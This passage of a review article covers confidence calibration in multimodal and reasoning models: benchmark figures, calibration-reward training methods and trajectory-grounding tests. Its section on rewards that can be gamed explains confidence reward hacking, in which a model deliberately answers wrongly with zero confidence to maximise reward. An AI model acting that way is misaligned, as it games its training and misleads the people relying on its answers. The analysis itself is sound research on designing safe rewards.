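Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. The best evidence is that o3 and o4-mini both had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all five benchmarks than o1, which comes from the same company but reasons only in text. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini was better calibrated than o1 despite being slightly less accurate, so accuracy cannot explain its advantage there.

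However, the conclusion rests on two models from one company, o3 and o4-mini, which differ from o1 in more than their use of images. On MathVision, o3 and o4-mini differ in ECE by 0.216, while o4-mini and o1 differ by only 0.120. If reasoning with images were the main cause, one would expect o3 and o4-mini to be more alike.

The IsoBench results also include games in text form, with no image to reason with. On these, o3 had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.425 for o1 and 0.460 for GPT-4.1. Higher accuracy may explain some of this, but on the chess puzzles, where all the strongest models scored below 10%, Xuan and colleagues found moderate calibration only in o3. Something else in o3's training may therefore have made it more cautious in general. Xuan and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause because OpenAI has not published how the two models work.

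### Models from 2026

Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these studies. Models released in 2026 appear to have no published calibration figures for video or audio questions. For images, the evidence on these models comes mainly from one study, which reports its results as plots, and a benchmark, in which most questions have no image.

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) showed eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a grid of 12 to 18 similar pictures of dogs, baskets or abstract shapes. The models had to find the picture that matched a description and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, they received a full description and answered at once. In the other conditions, they could ask questions, starting from a full description, a single vague detail or nothing.

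Most models were overconfident at most confidence levels. They stated lower confidence when they started with less information, but not low enough to match their accuracy. The overconfidence was greatest when they started from a vague detail or from nothing. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 66.1% with the full description alone and 43.2% when it had to learn everything by asking questions.

Wang and Rambow also calculated ECE, but relied mainly on plots because ECE gave little information beyond accuracy. The rank correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.96. A strong negative correlation is expected when models state similar confidence whatever their ability, because the less accurate models then have higher ECE.

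A smaller experiment varied how much GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini reasoned before answering. More reasoning slightly improved calibration, with most of the gain coming between no reasoning and a medium amount. It also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the abstract shapes from 52.4% to 60.7% when the model could ask questions, so higher accuracy may again partly explain the better calibration.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reported poor calibration for every model tested. The encyclopaedia entry of the same name lists newer results, dated 18 February 2026, from Scale AI, one of the benchmark's creators.

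| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 0.83 |

These figures provide little information about images in particular. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, only 14% of the 2,500 questions, or about 350, require a diagram or figure. The published error combines these questions with the rest.

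Scale AI's figures are root-mean-square calibration errors, not ECEs. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. If half the answers fall in bins with a gap of 0.6 and the other half in bins with no gap, ECE is 0.30 but the root-mean-square error is 0.42.

The way the questions were chosen adds to the apparent overconfidence. A question entered the set only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose one of those models is right on 80% of the questions for which it states 80% confidence. The filter keeps mainly the 20% it gets wrong, so the model looks badly overconfident on the questions that remain. The effect should be weaker for newer models that weren't used in the filtering.

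Accuracy also affects calibration error, but does not fully explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 11 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, yet its calibration error was slightly higher. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, three models with accuracies between 19% and 22% had calibration errors of 0.34, 0.39 and 0.72. Such large differences at similar accuracy show that some models state confidence that better matches their accuracy than others do.

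A low calibration error does not prove that a model's answers are good. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question on this benchmark wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible error.

More figures exist for text questions, but they vary too much between benchmarks to be used to estimate the missing figures for images. On multiple-choice questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a smoothed calibration error, similar to ECE, of 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Gemini was the most accurate model, at 82.7%. On factual questions from many cultures and languages, *MSQA* (2026) found an ECE of 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.341 for GPT-5.2, but still described GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated.

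*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of logical proofs. Claude's accuracy was only 41%, so its mean confidence can have been no higher than about 54%. That is far below the 90% or more implied for most models in Xuan and colleagues' study on problems of similar difficulty.

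## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes several replies to each question, software checks the answers, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 10% confidence therefore gets the same reward as one stated with 100% confidence, so the training does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

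Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how training for correctness affects calibration in a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B. Using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, they found that this training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. The lower ECE came entirely from the higher accuracy. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and a model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same values. On six other text benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

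### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

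E[R] = p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward, p² − (c − p)², is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gains by giving more accurate answers. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% gives an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. Giving an answer with an 80% chance of being correct, and stating 80%, raises the expected reward to 0.64.

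On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an accuracy of 62.1%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict the errors of the model they had trained for correctness. The classifier did slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, and using it requires running a second large model.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. Leaving out this analysis at test time raised ECE to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. The improvement carried over only partly to the six other benchmarks, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.21. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question tended to add up to more than 100%.

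### Rewards that a model can game

The correctness term in RLCR prevents a model from maximising its reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. With the penalty −(c − y)² alone, such an answer earns 0, the highest possible reward, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 70% earns −0.21 on average.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this strategy confidence reward hacking and derive conditions that rule it out. One result concerns the weight k of the confidence penalty in

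R = y − k(c − y)²

This reward can favour wrong answers unless k is at most 1. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 2 and p = 0.3 this is −0.12, so the model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

A logarithmic penalty has the same problem at any weight. If a correct answer earns 1 + log c and a wrong one earns log(1 − c), an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being correct is below about 65%. The model could then earn a higher reward by giving up on those questions. Tan and colleagues report this kind of hacking on some questions when they train text-only models with unsafe rewards.

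Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. When the true chance of being correct is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward under RLCR by 0.04. Another reward that Tan and colleagues study gives c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Its expected value is also highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance, but in the same example stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. In their text-only experiments, rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models. Since all the safe rewards have the same optimum, such differences appear only when training stops short of it.

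### Separate rewards for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) extends RLCR to questions about images. The model gives separate confidence scores for its description of the image and its reasoning, as in the bridge example. A penalty like RLCR's compares the harmonic mean of the two scores with the correctness of the answer.

The penalty cannot teach the model which score should be low, because swapping the two scores leaves their harmonic mean unchanged. The visual score therefore needs a target of its own, but the training data do not say whether a description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues construct a target from two measurements:

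- They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the same description change, using KL divergence. A large change indicates that the description depends on the image.
- They measure the average entropy of the token probabilities with the full image. Low entropy indicates that the model had few competing ways to continue the description.

The raw visual certainty is log(KL divergence) − log(entropy). The software subtracts the batch average, divides by the standard deviation and applies a sigmoid. Suppose one description has a divergence of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.4, and another has 0.2 and 0.8. Their raw values are 0.69 and −1.39. In a batch with an average of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.04, the targets for the visual score are 0.73 and 0.27.

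Because these targets are relative, an average description gets about 0.5 whether the model describes images well or badly. The visual score is therefore not trained to be the probability that a description is right. The raw measure is also only a moderate guide to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.746 for separating correct from incorrect descriptions among 1,500 judged by Gemini 3 Pro.

Xiao and colleagues also weight individual words in a description differently during training. If a reply scores below the average for its question, training penalises words with low visual certainty up to 10% more and words with high visual certainty up to 10% less.

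The table shows average results on 13 image benchmarks for Qwen3-VL 4B. Each row from the third onwards adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Word-level adjustment (full method) | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

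Asking for two scores made almost no difference until the visual score had its own target. The full method, VL-Calibration, reduced the 8B model's ECE to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the strongest competing method. Higher accuracy explains at most a third of its advantage in ECE over RLCR, and its higher AUROC shows that its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better. Xiao and colleagues report that the differences from RLCR are statistically significant, but their test repeats only the evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

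Using the harmonic mean also mattered. Training with the ordinary average instead gave an ECE of 0.145, and training with the lower of the two scores gave 0.121.

The benefit varied by subject. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, barely better than the best competing method's 0.340, although the 8B model's ECE improved from 0.357 to 0.220. Many of the other benchmarks consist of mathematics problems with diagrams.

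Xiao and colleagues' reward weights the confidence penalty at 2 and correctness at 1, which makes it unsafe by Tan and colleagues' criterion. A model with less than a 50% chance of answering correctly could earn more by deliberately answering wrong and giving a reasoning score of 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0 whatever the visual score. Average accuracy rose, so there is no sign of widespread gaming, but gaming on the hardest questions might not show up in an average.

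To test whether confidence responds to missing visual information, Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures.

| Model | Mean confidence with image | Mean confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 93% | 70% |
| RLCR | 94% | 53% |
| VL-Calibration | 83% | 22% |

VL-Calibration reduced confidence most when the image was missing, but a missing image is easier to notice than a misread detail. Wrong answers with an overall confidence above 40% occurred most often because the model misperceived the image or described something that was not there. The visual score therefore still misses many of the errors it should detect.

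### Ranking replies instead of setting a target

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid setting a target for each confidence. Their model writes eight replies to the same question, and the reward falls unless each correct reply has a confidence at least 0.05 higher than each wrong one. The penalty for one such pair is

max(0, 0.05 − (c(correct) − c(wrong)))

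A second penalty applies to pairs of original and corrupted images, and requires lower confidence for the corrupted version.

The ranking penalty cannot fix overconfidence, because lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.05, so replies at 95% and 90% incur no penalty. The table gives Cui and colleagues' results, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with clean and corrupted images.

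| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 7B accuracy | ECE | InternVL3.5 8B accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.6% | 0.330 | 43.8% | 0.359 |
| With corruption penalty | 62.0% | 0.305 | 52.0% | 0.358 |
| With ranking penalty | 65.6% | 0.340 | 55.7% | 0.336 |
| With both | 63.4% | 0.284 | 54.4% | 0.311 |

The ranking penalty raised accuracy for both models, but it made ECE slightly worse for Qwen2.5-VL. Using both penalties gave the lowest ECE, though the models remained badly calibrated. With both penalties, Qwen2.5-VL had a Brier score of 0.300, while stating 63% confidence for every answer would have given 0.23. Cui and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would directly test whether the ranking penalty improved the ranking.

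The results also do not show that confidence falls when images get worse. For Qwen2.5-VL with both penalties, the implied confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was 91% on clean images and 92% on severely corrupted ones. Accuracy fell by only two points, so the corruption may have left most questions answerable. In a separate experiment, models trained with heavier corruption were worse calibrated on both clean and corrupted images.

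### Blurring an object to teach lower confidence

Supervised training takes a different approach and gives the model examples with the confidence it should state. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, create such examples by damaging images. Software finds the object that a question concerns, traces its outline and adds random noise inside it, while the background stays sharp. The number of noise steps depends on the chosen confidence label c, in percent:

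steps = maximum steps × (1 − c/100)

A label of 100% means the image has no added noise, and a label of 70% means noise was added for 30% of the maximum number of steps. The model receives the noisy image, the question and an answer, and learns to reply with the label when asked how certain the answer is.

The next stage is preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour one reply over another. Zhao and colleagues use the label as the preferred reply and 100% minus the label as the rejected one. For a label of 70%, the model learns to prefer "70%" to "30%". This comparison does not discourage the model from stating 100%, and the two replies are identical when the label is 50%.

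The noise level is a questionable target for confidence because it measures damage to the image, not the chance of a correct answer. A large red bus may still be easy to recognise at half the maximum noise, while a small fork may become unrecognisable at far less. If the model is right about the bus 95% of the time, a label of 50% trains it to be underconfident. An undamaged image gets a label of 100% even if the model's answer is wrong.

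The scale is also arbitrary. Each noise step multiplies what remains of the original image by the same factor. If the maximum number of steps leaves 1% of the image, half as many steps leave 10%, yet the label is 50%. A developer could instead run the model on many images at each noise level and use its measured accuracy as the label. This still would not cover questions about objects absent from the image, because there is no object to obscure with noise.

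Zhao and colleagues tested the method on POPE and AMBER, two benchmarks for false claims about images. They measured accuracy as the share of questions where the correct answer received the highest stated confidence. For Qwen2-VL 7B on the easiest part of POPE, accuracy rose from 11% to 71%, but ECE only fell from 0.412 to 0.405. The model's ECE also stayed near 0.4 after training in the other four tests. InternVL2 8B was better calibrated to begin with, and its ECE on the hardest part of POPE fell from 0.185 to 0.129. These results fit the objection to the labels, since blurring can teach a model which answers deserve more confidence without teaching it the right percentage.

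*ConfTuner* uses the correctness of the model's own answers instead of an artificial label. It reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence value i from 0 to 100, and minimises

L = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If a model's answer is wrong and it gives a 60% probability to stating "90" and a 40% probability to stating "50", its loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.59. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to its true chance of being correct.

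The published results for ConfTuner cover only text. Average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. Xiao and colleagues adapted ConfTuner to image questions and found that RLCR performed better.

### Why stated values stay concentrated

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model produces. Wang and colleagues found that the confidence values of text-only reasoning models clustered at the high end, and this clustering persisted when they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR.

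Their explanation comes from the gradient. Suppose the model states value i with probability πᵢ, and let uᵢ be the expected reward for that value and ū the average over all values. The training signal for value i is then

πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

A confidence value that the model rarely states gets a weak training signal, even if stating it would bring a much higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model states 95% in 99 out of 100 replies and 50% in the other one. The signal towards 50% is 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be 0.051, about 25 times as strong. Sampling makes the problem worse, because with eight replies per question, 50% would appear for only about one question in 13.

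ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form, so rare values also get a weak signal. However, the loss includes every value at each step, whether or not the model samples it.

The concentration limits how well confidence follows difficulty. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also say that AUROC did not improve during training, but in their final results, average AUROC on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after RLCR. The concentration therefore slows learning but does not prevent it.

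The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, correct replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The targets average 60%, so they match the model's measured accuracy, unlike labels based on noise.

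Before balancing, 61% of the confidence targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model often solves a question every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore select equal numbers of replies for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected replies, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

| Training | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Other subjects AUROC | Other subjects ECE |
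|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT also improved average AUROC and ECE for the four other reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested, without lowering average accuracy. All of these experiments use text questions, and the training questions cover only mathematics. The remaining error is again much larger on other subjects than on mathematics.

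Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that confidence scores for image questions need not cluster severely around a few values. After VL-Calibration training, replies with visual scores between 0.8 and 0.9 had reasoning scores from 0.1 to 1.0. Their model had only eleven possible values for each score, which may make rare values easier to produce than on a scale from 0 to 100.

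## Whether stated confidence depends on the image and the reasoning

A low calibration error doesn't show how a model arrives at its confidence. The model might check its reading of the image and its reasoning, or it might rely only on how often it gets that kind of question wrong. The difference matters when a model misreads one number in a simple chart, because only a check of that answer would lower its confidence. To find out, researchers change the image, or the text the model wrote before stating its confidence, and measure whether the confidence changes.

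### Damaged images

In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus about images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They used 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 hard ones about Japanese photographs collected by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, and they checked every answer by hand.

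Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence fell less. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but at the second level of noise it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, ECE rose with severity for every model and every kind of damage, and a straight line explained 68% to 95% of the variation. On the easy questions, the trend was that clear only for Claude and Gemini with Gaussian noise. With so few questions, a single answer changes accuracy by about three percentage points, so the small effects on the easy set are uncertain.

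When images were severely damaged, the models sometimes refused to answer, and Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded these refusals from both accuracy and confidence. Refusing is also a reaction to a bad image, so the confidence figures understate how much the models responded to the damage. GPT-4V refused far more of the hard questions than the easy ones, and it had the lowest ECE of the three models on both sets. Refusals were more common for blur than for noise, and the models sometimes mistook noisy images for pointillist paintings. Seifi and colleagues cite Wang and Nalisnick (2025) as evidence that prompts that let a model abstain improve robustness.

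For 13 further questions, which involved counting, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. Most of the time, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it, even for undamaged images. Refusals did not help, as GPT-4V refused only nine times in 208 attempts, Gemini twice and Claude never.

### Training on clean and noisy images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added more and more noise to the parts of an image that contain the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply while average confidence barely changed. However, this confidence is not a number that the model states. It comes from the token probabilities, averaged over the whole reply, and for each token it is

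−(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. The paper describes lower values as more certain, but for k above 1 the opposite is true. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the value is 2.31, and if they have 50% each, it is 0.69. The training reward also treats high values as confident, so the description is probably a slip.

To make confidence depend more on the image, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with reinforcement learning on 1,936 questions. Each question came with its original image and a copy with noise in the regions that CLIP's attention marks as important. In addition to rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, the model received

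α · tanh(β(C − C′)) + (2y − 1) · C(normalised)

where C is the confidence with the original image, C′ the confidence with the noisy one, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constants α and β set the size and steepness of the first term, which rewards the model for being more confident with the original image. The second term rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones.

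The second term rewards extreme confidence rather than accurate confidence, unlike the RLCR reward. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the term's expected value is (2p − 1) · C(normalised), which is highest at full confidence when p is above 50% and at zero confidence when p is below 50%. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, a model therefore maximises the term by stating 100% confidence.

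The table gives results on MathVision for several ways of altering the image. The confidence columns give the change in confidence relative to the original image, on the researchers' own scale.

| Image | Confidence change, before training | After | ECE, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.646 | 0.622 | 0.548 | 0.594 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
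| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.662 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.552 | 0.573 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.654 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.617 |

After training, stated confidence changed much more when images were damaged, including in ways that were not in the training data. Calibration hardly improved, and confidence was still far too high. ECE on the original images fell by 0.023, and the rise in benchmark accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4% could account for all of that reduction.

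The much larger accuracy gains that Du and colleagues report come mostly from a second stage, which samples several answers and queries Gemini 2.5 Pro. This stage raised accuracy on MathVision to 38.0% without the new training and to 42.4% with it.

### Swapping the answer

A model's trajectory is the text it writes before stating its confidence, including what it sees, how it reasons and what it answers. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) studied the effect of the answer in text-only models. They kept the question fixed, replaced the answer and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each confidence value. The probabilities usually stayed almost the same. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and consider it a primary cause of overconfidence. Their fine-tuning method, also called ADVICE, teaches a model to take its answer into account when stating its confidence.

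Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the problem with a text-only model that was 90% confident that a person was born in 1980 and also 90% confident that the same person was born in 1990. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined the internal components of text-only models and found a small group that inflates stated confidence. These components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

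### Swapping parts of the trajectory

Yang and colleagues extended the test to questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL with its VL-Calibration version, which gives separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning. For questions from four mathematics benchmarks, they had another model write five alternative versions of the visual description or the reasoning. They inserted each version, left the rest of the response unchanged and recorded the probability of every confidence score from 0 to 10. They tested the effect of the answer in the same way, by swapping candidate answers.

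To compare two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows how often it was at most 0.1, which Yang and colleagues count as nearly unchanged.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL 4B | VL-Calibration 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
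| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence depends little on the trajectory and that calibration training can reduce this dependence further. But their instructions to the other model weaken this conclusion. They asked for descriptions that were consistent with the image, and for descriptions and reasoning that preserved the final answer. If two descriptions are both accurate, a model that takes them into account should report the same confidence with either one.

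The answer swaps have a similar problem. If all five candidate answers are different, at most one is correct, so at least six of the ten possible pairs consist of two wrong answers. A model that recognised every wrong answer could give both answers in such a pair the same low confidence.

The divergence is also a poor measure of how far confidence moves. If all the probability shifts from a score of 9 to 8, the divergence is 1, although confidence has changed by only 10 points. If the probabilities of scores 9 and 5 change from 80% and 20% to 50% each, the divergence is only 0.07, although expected confidence has fallen from 82% to 70%.

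Yang and colleagues averaged the divergences of VL-Calibration's two scores, which makes the model look less responsive than it is. If a new description shifts the visual score by 0.18 and leaves the reasoning score unchanged, as it should, the average is 0.09. This counts as nearly unchanged, but the same shift in Qwen3-VL's single score would not count as such. The gap between the two models was also much smaller at 8B, where the share for visual descriptions was 64–73% for Qwen3-VL and 70–79% for VL-Calibration.

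### Hiding the trajectory

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues let each model write its own trajectory, then hid parts of it by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a transformer's later tokens draw on earlier ones. The hidden tokens kept their place in the sequence and the answer remained visible, but the model could no longer draw directly on the hidden tokens when it stated its confidence.

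Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share of the reasoning trajectory increased from 0% to 75%, but rose again when the whole trajectory was hidden. The same rise appeared in all the other methods tested, including RLCR and ConfTuner. The paper argues that a model which evaluated its reasoning would become steadily less confident as more of it was hidden.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't necessarily lower confidence. If the reasoning contains an error or expresses doubt, hiding it should raise confidence. Random gaps also leave fragments unlike a model's usual input, which may lower confidence by itself. Hiding all the reasoning leaves a question, an image and an answer, which is closer to an ordinary prompt.

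Some of the reasoning may also have affected the stated confidence through the visible answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that text-only models compute their confidence while writing the answer and store it in positions close to the answer. If the answer's tokens drew on the reasoning before the software hid it, they could have carried information from it to the stated confidence.

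### Confidence before and after "wait"

The third experiment used expressions of doubt that the models generated themselves. Yang and colleagues searched the trajectories for phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake", and found at least one in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's trajectories and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut the text just before each phrase, and again at the end of the sentence that followed. After each cut, they added the model's original final answer and measured the model's confidence in it.

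Confidence changed by at most two percentage points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and neither model's confidence fell consistently. In one example, Qwen3-VL expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and still rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

A drop is not always the right response, because a recheck may confirm the earlier result. One sentence is often too short to show how the recheck turns out. By this measure, VL-Calibration also reacted more often than the untrained model, which does not fit the claim that calibration training weakens the link between confidence and trajectory. (The comparison is imperfect, because it uses VL-Calibration's reasoning score and Qwen3-VL's overall score.)

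### Two trajectory-grounding scores

Yang and colleagues turn the experiments into two scores. Both use the expected confidence μ instead of the written number. The first compares a model's confidence with and without access to its own trajectory:

TGS-self = E[ μ(C | trajectory) − μ(C | hidden trajectory) ]

The second compares a good version of one part of the trajectory with a bad version of the same part:

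TGS-pair = E[ μ(C | good version) − μ(C | bad version) ]

Here a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, wrote the good versions given the correct answer. Each bad version contains a single error, such as a false object count in the description, a wrong calculation in the reasoning or a different answer, while the other parts of the trajectory stay the same. The test set has 18,295 examples for each of the three parts, and the final score is their average.

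| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration 4B | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration 8B | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These are averages over ten benchmarks. For the 8B model, calibration training reduced ECE by four fifths, but TGS-self became slightly negative, meaning the model was a little more confident without access to its own reasoning. For the 4B model, the 95% confidence interval for VL-Calibration's TGS-self includes zero.

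A model that relies completely on its trajectory can have a TGS-self of zero, although Yang and colleagues interpret a value near zero as a sign that the model ignores its trajectory. Suppose a model is right half the time. With its reasoning visible, it gives 90% confidence to half of its answers and 10% to the others. With the reasoning hidden, it gives 50% to all of them. The reasoning changes every confidence by 40 points, but the changes cancel, so TGS-self is zero. TGS-self is also zero for any model that is calibrated both with and without its reasoning, because its average confidence equals its accuracy in both cases.

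A positive score is not necessarily good either. Qwen3-VL 8B's score of 0.079 means that reading its own reasoning raised its confidence by about 8 points on average. The model was already badly overconfident, so part of the drop to −0.018 may be an improvement.

TGS-pair avoids this problem because the better version is known in advance. Its values were positive for both models on all ten benchmarks, so confidence changed in the right direction, but a planted error lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 points on average. Calibration training reduced this effect at 8B, and the difference at 4B was within the margin of error.

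Some of the errors were hard to spot. In the median case, the bad descriptions and reasoning differed from the good ones in fewer than 2% of words. When InternVL3.5 8B saw both versions side by side, it identified the bad one in 72% to 76% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so if it guessed whenever it could not tell, it recognised the error in only about half of the pairs. A model of similar size that rates one version at a time would probably miss even more, so a low TGS-pair may partly reflect a failure to find errors.

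The final answer is also correct in both versions when the error is in the description or the reasoning, so a single score for the chance that the answer is correct should change little. This does not explain small changes in VL-Calibration's scores, because Yang and colleagues used its visual score for errors in the description and its reasoning score for errors in the reasoning. The effect was still smallest for errors in the description, so a score that is supposed to rate the model's description of the image changes only slightly when that description contains a false statement.

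### What else could explain the confidence

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty. In the simplest case, it would give every answer the same confidence, like the ten answers at 60% in the first section, and its AUROC would be 0.5. VL-Calibration training raised the 8B model's AUROC from 0.561 to 0.768, so its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

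The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues took these AUROC and ECE values from Xiao and colleagues instead of measuring them again. In a separate comparison with InternVL3.5, they list an AUROC of 0.664 and an ECE of 0.275 for the same untrained 8B model.

A model can also get a high AUROC without using the reasoning. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it states 90% confidence for every easy question and 30% for every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81. It only has to tell easy questions from hard ones, which it could do from the question and the image.

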